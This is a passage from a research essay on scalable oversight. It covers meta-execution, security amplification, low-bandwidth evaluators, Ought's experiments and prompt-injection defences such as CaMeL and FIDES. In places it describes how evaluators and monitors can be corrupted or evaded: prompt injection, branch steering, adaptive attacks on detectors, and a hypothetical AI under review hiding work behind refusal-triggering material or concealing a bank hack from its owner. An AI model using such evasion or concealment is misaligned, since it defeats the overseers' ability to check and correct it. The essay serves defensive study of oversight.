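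The problem came from treating a rough description of the user's wishes as a complete goal. Nobody decided to take control away from her. The first evaluator described her wishes honestly, and the second did what the question asked. A person helping her directly would probably have suggested a plan and asked what she thought. The evaluators could have done the same if the second sub-question had been "Which plans should we offer her, and what should she know about each one?"

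A reviewer who looks at either node alone will find a reasonable question and a competent answer. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to look at the node above and consider what the two sub-questions do together. Besides common sense and good intentions, the evaluator there needs some understanding of when pursuing a goal becomes a way of overriding the person who set it. A sufficiently paranoid evaluator might manage this today, but a better theory of what makes a group incorrigible would be safer.

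### Patterns that spread through the group

The group can also favour certain patterns of thought without any evaluator intending it. Evaluators read many answers and pass on the ones they find useful. Any trait that makes them more likely to pass on an answer will become more common, such as a confident tone or a tendency to make follow-up questions seem unnecessary.

A small advantage can have a large effect over many rounds. If 1% of answers use a certain style, and evaluators pass on that style 10% more often than the alternatives at each round, it will account for 54% of the answers after 50 rounds. This can happen without any evaluator changing much or doing anything worse than preferring one honest-looking answer to another.

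Unlike the attractors in section 2, which persist because each reader tends to restore them, the pattern here spreads because the group keeps choosing it over its rivals. Most worryingly, the group might select a pattern that in effect pursues a goal of its own. For example, advice about how to split questions might spread because it leads evaluators to ask for more of it. The advice could then steadily change in ways that get it used more, while the evaluators saw only a helpful working method.

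No experiment has shown this happening in a tree of evaluators, and the argument is vague about what counts as a pattern and how strong the selection would be. The researcher who raised the problem found it confusing, but thought that methods for making individual evaluators more secure might also work on groups. There was no way to analyse such groups, so it is hard to say whether a given tree has the problem.

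### Good predictions that don't fit together

*Predicting HCH using expert advice* considers an AI system that predicts a single human as well as its limited abilities allow. Combining these predictions does not, in general, give a good prediction of HCH.

Small errors add to the difficulty because they accumulate. If a result depends on 100 answers, and the predictor gets each one right 99% of the time with independent errors, all 100 will be right only about 37% of the time.

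A tree can also go wrong even when each prediction is as good as possible. Suppose a person always gives distances in kilometres or always gives them in miles, and the predictor can't know which. Its best prediction at any one node gives each unit an even chance. When the tree adds two distances, it will mix miles with kilometres half the time, which the person would never do. The predictor has treated the two answers as independent, although both depend on the same unknown fact.

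### Sound evidence and a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues worry about misleading safety assessments, which can arise in a similar way. In plans to automate alignment research, people and AI agents combine many research results into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective.

Splitting the assessment into sub-questions still leaves difficult judgements. One sub-question might be how much researchers can learn about an agent from an experiment on a *model organism*, a different model that they have deliberately given a fault so they can study it. This is a *fuzzy* task, meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Existing oversight proposals assume that a person can judge each sub-question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting can still be worthwhile if the parts are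 easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

Combining the answers to sub-questions is difficult even if people judge each answer correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. If the evidence is independent, the remaining risk is very low. But all ten papers may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

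An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, the agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer. Each paper reports one test, and the agent passes them all. An agent that isn't scheming passes each test 80% of the time. A scheming agent passes 40% of the time if the shared theory is right, but 80% of the time if it is wrong. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, so a scheming agent's overall chance of passing any one test is 44%.

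| Number of papers | Probability of scheming if the papers were independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

Each paper states the strength of its own evidence correctly, as the first row shows, but treating ten papers as independent understates the risk by a factor of about 36. More papers of the same kind make the error worse, because the estimate that assumes independence keeps shrinking while the correct probability never falls below 9%. If the developers were willing to release an agent with a 1% risk of scheming, they would mistakenly release this one after eight papers.

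This is awkward for oversight methods that look for a faulty step. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so an opponent can defeat it by finding one false step. None of the ten papers contains a false step, so an opponent would have to attack the way the assessment combines them, which requires knowing about the shared theory.

Shared theories are only one source of correlation. Copies of one model share weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these correlations. If two people each toss a fair coin and a third reports whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent, but together those two determine the remaining one. Correlations can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

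Some safety engineers map such connections with *Bayesian belief networks*, diagrams that show which uncertainties affect which others. Bowkis and colleagues think these networks may help, though a network can include only connections that someone has noticed. An agent could instead pick out a few key papers, which would simplify the correlations, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

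## Splitting questions until each piece is too simple to do harm

Someone has to read a question before splitting it, so an ordinary decomposition tree doesn't protect the evaluator at the top. Paul Christiano's answer is *meta-execution*, in which many evaluators work on a question and each sees only a small piece of the input or the reasoning. The hope is that the group can handle a text that would corrupt any one member, because no member reads all of it.

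### Answering a question nobody has read

Meta-execution relies on *pointers*, labels such as #1 that stand for text the evaluator hasn't seen. An evaluator can open a pointer or include it unopened in a question for someone else. Ought describes how a worker with fifteen minutes could start summarising a novel this way. The worker opens #1 and finds the book's first sentence and a pointer to the rest. Opening the second pointer gives the next sentence and another pointer, which the worker can hand to a colleague at any time.

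Pointers can hide the question as well as the material. The first evaluator receives something like "What should we do about the input #1?" Opening #1 shows only that it is a question with a first word, #2, and further words, #3. Opening #2 may show only that it is a word with a first letter, #4.

Take the sentence "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still." It is a shortened version of one that Wei Dai, a critic of the proposal, picked because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano sketched how a group could work out what it means. Here is what some of the evaluators would see:

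| Evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| A | What does the sentence with the words #1 mean? | Cuts the list of words in two at each possible place and asks what the parts could mean |
| B | What could the phrase with the words #2 mean? | Cuts the list again in the same way |
| C | What could the word "children" mean? | Lists the possible meanings |
| D | A noun phrase refers to #3. A verb phrase implies that its subject has the property #4. What could they mean together? | Replies "that #3 has the property #4" |
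| E | How plausible is it that a speaker meant #5? | Asks what would follow from #5 and how else people might have put it |

Of these five, only C reads a word of the sentence. D joins the subject to the verb without learning that the subject refers to children and the verb to sitting still.

The answer also comes out in pieces. A program that needs the reply as text requests the first character and then the rest, and it can reduce each request to yes-or-no questions. Each evaluator has a budget, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses some of it. Messages can't be changed once written, so evaluators needn't worry about who else relies on them. They only have to send back the most helpful reply they can.

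This process is slow because cutting the eleven-word sentence at every possible place, and then cutting the parts the same way, produces 59,049 questions about phrases. Most are repeats, since the sentence contains only 66 different phrases, so storing the answers saves time. Hiding the words also makes answers easier to reuse, because D's reply fits any subject and any verb phrase.

Christiano's sketch still produced only the more literal reading, in which some of these children couldn't sit still. Dai had also seen a looser reading, in which the undisciplined children tended to be restless. Christiano thought finding this second reading might take a search through a very large collection of sentences.

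Donovan, a reader of the proposal, asked whether HCH with pointers mainly makes the group more capable, while the extra step of asking what to do about a hidden question mainly makes it more secure. That seems broadly right, because pointers alone let evaluators handle long inputs, but the root evaluator still reads the question.

### Why the group should be harder to attack

*Security amplification* means combining evaluators into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. It has to work without anyone knowing what the evaluators' weaknesses are, since the attacker may be cleverer than the designers. Christiano's argument assumes that every question has a *complexity*, a number that is higher for questions that are harder to come across. It then goes as follows:

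1. The simplest attack on a single evaluator has complexity kᴬ, so every question simpler than that is safe.
2. A group can answer any question more complex than k⁰ by splitting it into strictly simpler ones. Questions of complexity k⁰ are too simple to split.
3. k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, so the questions at which splitting stops are all safe.
4. The group can therefore break an input of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces simpler than kᴬ, none of which is an attack.
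5. So the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one evaluator.

Designers could then build a group out of such groups, which would be even harder to attack, and repeat this until no feasible attack is left. Training a single model to imitate each group keeps the amount of computation manageable. But this process would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and training can introduce new ones.

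The argument has a small gap because it doesn't require every split to remove at least some fixed amount of complexity. If the reductions kept shrinking, the pieces could stay above kᴬ forever. The argument also assumes that a group of helpful evaluators will itself be helpful, but the assistant in section 3 that planned a user's week shows how this can fail.

What an evaluator sees depends on both the input and how other evaluators have chosen to describe it. An attacker who controls only the input has to find one that the evaluators' descriptions will turn into an attack. To exploit a magic phrase, for example, the attacker would have to get the evaluators to write the phrase themselves. Evaluators can make this harder by varying their descriptions at random.

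### Measuring how simple a question is

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He could use any strategy that isn't actively malicious, such as typing random characters, asking about something that happened to him, or dividing all possible questions into a hierarchy and tossing a coin at each fork. About half the time, he would pick a random question and then choose one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it.

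The probability that this whole process produces a question Q is µ(Q), and the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. A question's complexity therefore measures how long it would take to find by drawing questions from µ.

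Christiano extends the definition to cover an attacker or evaluator who chooses questions at random. If η(Q) is the probability of choosing Q, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. Suppose an evaluator chooses with equal probability among 1,024 wordings that each have a complexity of 30 bits. The complexity of that choice is only 20 bits, because a searcher would need far fewer draws to find any of the wordings than to find a particular one.

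With this definition, it is possible to work out when a sub-question is simpler than its parent. Suppose that answering any question raises N sub-questions, and that the sub-question Q′ can come up under several parents, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Half the time, the process picks a question and then one of its N sub-questions. Each parent Qᵢ therefore contributes µ(Qᵢ)/2N to the probability of Q′. Since the process can also produce Q′ in other ways,

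µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

A sub-question Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when Q makes up at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents of Q′. This means that someone who sees only Q′ has at most a 1 in 2N chance of correctly guessing that it came from Q.

If N is 16, that chance is 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so each sub-question has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. "When did this event happen?" discards a lot, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the Spanish flu or almost anything else in history. The table shows what the inequality guarantees for N = 16 if all the possible parents are equally likely:

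| Number of possible parents | Complexity of the sub-question compared with its parent |
|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 5 bits higher |
| 8 | Less than 2 bits higher |
| 32 | Lower |
| 64 | More than 1 bit lower |
| 1,024 | More than 5 bits lower |

The top row shows that the definition doesn't assume the problem away. In the vaccination example from section 3, three splits led from a harmless question about leaflets to a text chosen for its power to change minds. Even if each of those questions could have had only one parent, the last would be less than 15 bits more complex than the root. If ordinary inquiry leads to an attack in a few steps, the attack counts as fairly simple, and kᴬ is low.

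The tree also becomes enormous if each split removes little complexity. Reducing a question from 100 bits to 27 takes 73 levels if each split removes 1 bit, and a tree with 16 branches at every node would then have about 10⁸⁸ leaves. If each split removes 5 bits, the tree needs only 15 levels and has about 10¹⁸ leaves. Distillation avoids building the whole tree, but the trained model still has to answer well at every level.

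"There's no way that this is the right definition to use," Christiano wrote, though he expected that someone could find a better one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions in which the links between sub-questions and parents form a *small-set expander*, a network where most links from any small group of nodes lead outside the group. Presumably this would help because a few sub-questions would always connect to many possible parents, and so reveal little about which parent they came from. Nobody can calculate µ for an arbitrary question, so the definition helps people reason about kᴬ and k⁰ but not measure them.

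### How little an evaluator may see

Designers who can't measure complexity can still limit how much an evaluator sees. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes two versions of the evaluator found in Christiano's writing. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible and look at the results of any sub-tasks. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, the person may see only inputs from a set small enough to be presumed safe, and passes everything else on unread. This limit applies to the answers to sub-questions as well as the question itself.

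Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be, and he was unsure about sizes in between. Saunders converts this range into amounts of text and image. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it runs from all two-word phrases to all seven-word phrases. Typical English text is more predictable, so the range is longer, from about 10 words to 38. For a coarse greyscale image, it is 6 to 24 pixels.

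A later essay on HCH says Christiano considers about six common English words sure to be safe. Its writer agrees, and asks readers to recall the shortest argument that ever changed their mind about a moral question. But six words from a list of 1,000 common ones can form 10¹⁸ strings, which is in the range where Christiano was unsure. Six words may well be safe, since most of those strings are nonsense, but this isn't certain.

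One reviewer of that essay objected that even with a limit on each message, a short one can start a longer conversion. An evaluator who asks twenty follow-up questions and reads a six-word reply to each will have read 120 words. Low-bandwidth oversight answers this objection only if the limit applies to the total amount the evaluator sees, and if nobody remembers anything from one question to the next.

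Since the set of possible inputs is limited, someone could record the human's answer to each one and replace the human with a *lookup table*. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

If each answer took thirty seconds to write, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 400 person-years of full-time work, which is possible for a large workforce. The makers could check the answers in advance and add entries for misspelt questions and a thousand sanity checks. But a table can't make sense of an odd question that nobody planned for, as a human evaluator can.

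Much of amplification's early appeal was that a model could learn from people's reasoning, including common sense they can't put into words. With low-bandwidth oversight, the model instead learns from ways of reasoning that people have worked out explicitly. Saunders argues that before anyone could use this kind of oversight, researchers would have to know how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing helpfulness or ability, what exactly helpfulness means, and how a group of lookup tables could approach a hard philosophical question. High-bandwidth evaluators could use their own judgement for some of this, but one corrupted copy could easily corrupt others.

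Saunders warns readers who find a large team of sensible people plausible not to take further comfort from Christiano's belief that the approach can work. Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work, and that version looks very little like a team of people.

In the discussion of Saunders's essay, one commenter proposed using a high-bandwidth tree to design the low-bandwidth evaluator. Another warned that a corrupted tree might produce a design that corrupted whoever checked it. Keeping the first tree small might avoid this. A tree of 10²⁰ nodes might be very likely to contain a failure, while one of 10¹⁵ might not be, and the smaller tree could be enough to design the evaluator.

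### Knowledge that has no parts

Splitting a task can also destroy the ability to do it. Dai gives the example of a translator who learned French by reading thousands of sentences. The translator can translate a new sentence but can't explain every choice, because they can use some of what they know only when they read the sentence itself. If no evaluator may read the whole sentence, the group loses that knowledge. Christiano accepts this, and writes that after enough splitting the group may know no French at all and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary.

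He proposes splitting tasks anyway and letting the group learn what it needs from outside sources, such as dictionaries, collections of translated sentences or human translators. The group would have to weigh the value of each source against the danger of consulting it. As he admits, this doesn't remove the security problem, but it may separate that problem from the problem of training the evaluators.

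Dai replied that this detour could be harder than the original task. Machine-learning systems can learn from examples how to translate, but a group that translates by explicit steps may first have to master linguistics. If linguists are wrong about something, every evaluator will repeat the mistake. Ordinary training corrects a translation model by adjusting whichever parts contributed to a bad sentence, but a group of evaluators has no obvious way to tell which of its many small judgements was at fault.

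Predicting the properties of a molecule raises the same difficulty. A model can learn to do this directly from data, while evaluators who know physics would naturally split the task into steps of a quantum simulation, which may be much harder to learn. Christiano answered that the evaluators only have to find whatever pattern lets the ordinary model predict well, so they don't need to simulate anything. If that pattern has no visible structure, someone has to argue separately that it is safe to use, and the evaluators are then relying on something they don't understand.

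Some abilities that look indivisible may break down into simpler steps. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two people try to convince a judge about what an image shows. A player might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, support this with a claim about two lines that meet at an angle, and continue with simpler claims down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. But a critic pointed out that people can reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how they differ, so they would have no simpler claim to offer.

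### Whether limited evaluators can still reason about everything

Losing knowledge of French matters less if the evaluators can relearn it as a group. Christiano calls a set of evaluators *universal* if enough copies of them, suitably organised, can become arbitrarily capable. His "impoverished overseer" can respond to only the billion most common questions, and it isn't obvious that any number of such overseers could make a scientific discovery or notice that they had misunderstood a request.

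Evaluators who follow simple instructions can together carry out any computation, so universality is easy in a narrow sense. But the computation needs a program, and here the group has to work out that program itself.

If people can reason about everything, a sufficient set of questions exists, because all the questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be enough. Finding a small set is much harder. Christiano thinks that if amplification works, there is about an even chance it will use an explicit set that researchers understand rather than a messy one learned from people.

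The security argument depends on how large this set of questions has to be. For k⁰ to be lower than kᴬ, some set of questions must be rich enough to support all reasoning but too limited to express an attack. Nobody has shown that such a set exists, and letting the evaluators discuss more also lets an attacker say more to them.

### Whether helpfulness survives the splitting

Dai thinks the desire to be helpful may be like French, in that it relies on knowledge people mostly can't write down. To help someone well, people draw on what they know about that person and about human beings in general, and on a sense of how to balance what the person asked for against what they would want. An evaluator who sees only fragments can't use this knowledge, so the group would take requests too literally and fail to notice when a sentence had two meanings.

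Outside sources don't clearly solve this. If the group learns about helpfulness from a human adviser, it has to show the adviser either large pieces of text, which might corrupt them, or small ones, which leave out what the group needs to know. And if most of the knowledge comes from outside, it isn't clear what the evaluators add compared with ordinary machine learning.

Christiano replied that these concerns probably bear most on competence. His plan requires a system that reliably avoids incorrigible behaviour and is competent enough for this to lead towards good outcomes. Suppose an AI's owner asks it to make money, and it hacks into a bank unnoticed because it doesn't realise the owner would object. Christiano would count this as a lack of competence. The hack would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI had hidden it because it expected the owner to stop it. He thinks corrigibility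 failures are easier to prevent, because the system has to do something actively wrong, and he expects a competent system to avoid the bank mistake anyway.

The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard for evaluators to apply when they see only fragments of a plan. They have to recognise when the plan works by keeping the owner uninformed, and that may not be visible in any one fragment.

### An argument that convinces at every level

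Meta-execution may also help little against arguments that are more persuasive than they should be. Hiding individual words doesn't help, since someone eventually has to judge whether the argument is sound. The evaluators could do this more abstractly by asking whether a conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3, and then checking whether a description of their own reasoning still seems convincing. Christiano expects that people can find somewhat abstract methods that are more accurate than intuition, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

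The argument from section 2 that stays convincing at every level of description would pass every such check. This would limit security amplification, because attacking the group would never be harder than finding that argument, no matter how many times designers repeated the process.

Christiano found it difficult to imagine a plainly wrong argument that would pass every check, and he suspected that any argument that did might be convincing for good reasons. But the evaluators at every level are copies of the same person, so an error that person is prone to could pass every check for the same reason it passed the first.

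Christiano published the proposal for security amplification in October 2016. In a note added later, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". After that, people rarely discussed the idea. One reader searched the forum LessWrong, found a single passing reference in three years, and asked whether people had stopped caring about the problem or had found it too hard. Another reader doubted the premise, because a bureaucracy of well-behaved members doesn't necessarily behave well.

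### Experiments on evaluators with a restricted view

People can act as the evaluators, so parts of the idea are easy to test. Christiano spent a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

In late 2018, programmers worked on problems in relay, each with ten minutes to continue from the notes and code of people they hadn't met. The teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One programmer recalled inheriting a ten-page document that took the whole ten minutes to read. Teams made the most progress when an earlier programmer had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

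Ought then turned from solving problems to judging answers. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, describes a judge who has to decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, could have worked. Two experts who have read an article about the project give opposite answers, and the judge, who hasn't read it, chooses between them by asking simpler questions. Ought planned to gradually widen the gap between what the experts and the judge knew by letting the experts use whole books, then internet searches and finally specialist knowledge that the judge couldn't hope to acquire.

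In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested a stricter version in which no judge saw a whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step, such as a sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if every step passed.

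The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true, and their median estimate was 50%. In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, and *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
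| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With two other cut-offs, accuracy on the longer arguments fell to 59% and 55%, not far above chance. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe false claims. The results also don't show that splitting the argument further helped. Ought staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some judges saw more than one step of the same argument.

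The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the judge saw only quotations, and the evidence was too spread out for any 200-character quotation to convey.

Low-bandwidth oversight shortens inputs to make them safer, which leaves less room for manipulation but also removes context that would expose a mistake. In eight of the nine cases where judges wrongly accepted a claim, they didn't notice that necessary evidence was missing. The experiment included no text designed to turn a judge against the task, so it tested whether people can work with a restricted view, not whether the restriction protects them.

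Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with deeper trees and to move on to claims about collections of books. Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on LessWrong. A reader there later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for this approach to alignment.

Zhang and colleagues' later recursive language models treat a long prompt much as pointers do, but they are meant to handle long inputs, not to resist attacks. The 2026 study in which every item about deception came out wrong is closer to Ought's result, because in both, the pieces people saw left out what mattered most.

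## Rules, screening and programs that keep unsafe text from the evaluator

Splitting a question allows dangerous text into the tree but is meant to make the pieces harmless. A builder can also try to keep dangerous text away from evaluators altogether, by forbidding them to go near it, having someone inspect it first, or having a computer program handle it so that whoever makes the decisions never reads it.

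### Rules and the right to refuse

The writer who described threats and search strings as dangers to HCH also proposed giving the human rules before training starts. One rule might be never to run an open-ended search over possible computations. Another might be to reply "unable to safely answer this question" to anything about politics or decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, including how they should respond to threats. If the human follows the rules throughout training, a model trained on those answers should learn to follow them too.

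Let Q be the set of possible questions and A the set of possible answers. After n rounds of amplification and distillation, a model trained without rules computes a function

fₙ: Q → A.

The rulebook replaces it with

f′ₙ: Q → A*, where A* = A ∪ {error code}.

The new function is deliberately less capable than fₙ, because it returns the error code for many questions that fₙ would have tried to answer. The people who write the rulebook don't need to know which questions are unsafe, because they can forbid whole subjects and accept that this also blocks harmless ones.

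A rule about which questions to answer may apply too late, since an evaluator usually has to read a question to see that it is political. Restricting which questions can be asked works earlier, but requires the parent to foresee where a series of questions will lead. In the leaflet example from section 3, each step looked like ordinary public-health research.

Refusals also accumulate. Suppose evaluators refuse 1% of questions at random, and an answer depends on 200 of them. If one refusal makes the parent refuse too, only 13% of such answers are completed. If the parent continues without the missing answers, it has to guess how much they matter. An AI system under review could also add political material to the worst part of its work so that evaluators refuse to look at it. Whoever asked the root question would therefore have to treat a refusal as a reason not to approve the work.

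A model might also break the rules in new situations. It may encounter a stronger reason to break a rule than any in its training data, and the data don't determine what it should do then. What the builder should want is also unclear, since a sensible person would sometimes break a rule in any fixed rulebook.

Wei Dai objected that the rules exclude questions about politics and decision theory. He argued that moral and social progress is unavoidably political, so a system that refuses political questions would speed up technology without helping people use it wisely. Other people can also force decision theory questions on us, such as how to respond to a rival's threat or a possible partner's offer, and we would have to answer them without help from our most capable system.

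The rulebook's proposer accepted the point about politics, and thought people reason so badly about politics that the subject should wait for a better system, which HCH would help design. Decision theory was more worrying, because designing that system would probably require some of it. The proposer hoped researchers could avoid the most dangerous parts, but admitted that this answer was inadequate. Postponing a subject works only if nobody else can force researchers to deal with it sooner, which a rival with a capable AI could do.

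### Screening and its regress

Screening judges each text individually, so it can let through a harmless question about politics. One evaluator could inspect a question before another receives it. It could also check the record of another's work and discard the answer if there are signs that the other evaluator has turned against the task. Having one inspector for every evaluator roughly doubles the computation. Inspecting records doesn't protect an evaluator that has already read the question, but it may stop the damage from spreading.

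Someone has to read the text to screen it. If the screener is a copy of the evaluator, a text that corrupts one will corrupt the other, and the corrupted screener may pass it on as safe. A second screener to check the first doesn't help, because the second has to read the same text. If the screener reads a summary instead, whoever writes the summary still has to read the text, and could be corrupted into describing it as harmless. Reading the record of a corrupted evaluator's work carries the same risk, because the record contains the question that corrupted them.

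William Saunders suggested holding a debate over whether a question is too manipulative to look at, with a judge who doesn't read the question. But a debater wins by convincing the judge, by whatever means, so the debaters could manipulate the judge themselves. The judge also needs some way to check their claims. Letting them quote the question would expose the judge to part of it, but without quotes the judge has little evidence to use.

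The regress could end with pieces of text so simple that nobody needs to screen them. Screeners would then read a suspicious text through meta-execution, which works only if the danger is still recognisable once the text is in pieces.

It could also end with a screener that has different weaknesses from the evaluator, such as a small classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and has no goals to change. An unsafe text would then have to fool the classifier as well as corrupt the evaluator. This helps against accidental dangers, but an adversary can search for a text that does both.

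Researchers have tested such classifiers mostly against *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads (see section 2). Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) write in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* that detectors often do well on fixed collections of known attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to them. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites an experiment in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

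False alarms are a problem too. If one question in a million is unsafe and a detector wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones, it will block about 10,000 harmless questions for every unsafe one it catches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which narrow checks missed other kinds of attack, while broader checks blocked much more legitimate work.

The regress doesn't arise if the check ignores what the text means. A program can look up where a text came from, or pass on only numbers, and no wording in the text can make it do otherwise.

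### A planner that never reads the text

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an AI agent into two models. The *planner* receives the user's request and can take actions, but never sees untrusted text. The *reader* sees that text but can't act. The reader's output goes into a labelled variable, which the planner can pass on without reading its contents, much as evaluators pass on pointers in meta-execution.

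Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how it works:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before anyone reads untrusted text.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the reader whenever the plan needs something from a text.
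3. The interpreter stores each result with a tag that records where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or blocks the action.

The tags are needed because a good plan can still use a bad value. Suppose the reader extracts an address from a stranger's email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows, in a formal model of CaMeL, that the address stays marked as untrusted wherever it goes, so a policy can stop the program from sending a private file to it. An earlier system, f-secure, kept untrusted results away from the planner but, according to *SPA* (2026), didn't check every value that went into an action.

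The planner can work without seeing the text only if the text doesn't affect what it should do. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contains. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent, but doing whatever is on today's to-do list isn't. Much of oversight isn't data-independent either, because an evaluator who finds something odd has to ask about it.

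FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, can handle some of these tasks by letting the planner open a value if its type is narrow enough. Suppose a user wants an agent to check three emails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them asks for it. The reader answers yes or no, and the planner opens that answer. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and names into a variable, which the planner puts in the calendar without opening it. The planner's decisions therefore depend on one bit of information from the emails.

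*L3M* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that sorts bug reports. The reader chooses one of three words, which are fixed before it sees the page, and a program passes on only that word. Each call therefore gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent.

This makes menus comparable with the limits in section 4. Sixteen such words can form about 43 million combinations, which is within the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano guessed would be safe, but seventeen can form about 129 million, which exceeds that limit. A menu should also be safer than free text with the same information content, because an attacker can only choose among the given words.

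### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, with comparable task performance. Results for its successors depend heavily on the task. Jacob and colleagues tested three agents whose readers could return only numbers, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, apart from variables that the planner couldn't open:

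| Agent's task | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection | Successful attacks without protection | Successful attacks with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

There was no loss in scheduling because a list of free time slots contains nearly everything the planner needs. Bug reports are harder to fit into a form. The reader could choose from more than fifty kinds of bug and point to suspicious files and lines by number, but it couldn't pass on an explanation. The researchers also had to do considerable testing to find a form that worked this well. Oversight is probably more like bug fixing than scheduling, because often nobody thought to put the important detail on the form.

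Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent in four AgentDojo settings. Without protection, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, but 152 injections succeeded. When the researchers blocked risky actions after the agent had read untrusted text, it completed 42% of tasks and no injections succeeded. Under the same kind of policy, FIDES completed 50%, also with no successful injections. With a stronger model, its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16.

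Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear. Plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. In the paper's main result, the protected system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected system completed 62 by this measure but only 31 at the first attempt.

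The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES, which consults the planner at every step, used 29.6 times as many. A decomposition tree is closer to the FIDES version, because each answer may determine the next question. Better planners should reduce failures, since the planner's quality affected the results more than the choice of reader did.

### What the guarantee leaves out

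The separation guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. But the text can still corrupt the values that the plan uses, for example by getting the reader to return an empty summary. In a related problem that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, misleading content on a screen causes the reader to report something false, and the program follows the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. Neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably prevented this. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing the permitted destinations for each branch in advance, and asking the user for any critical value that no trusted source can supply. This limits the damage but gives some of the work back to the user.

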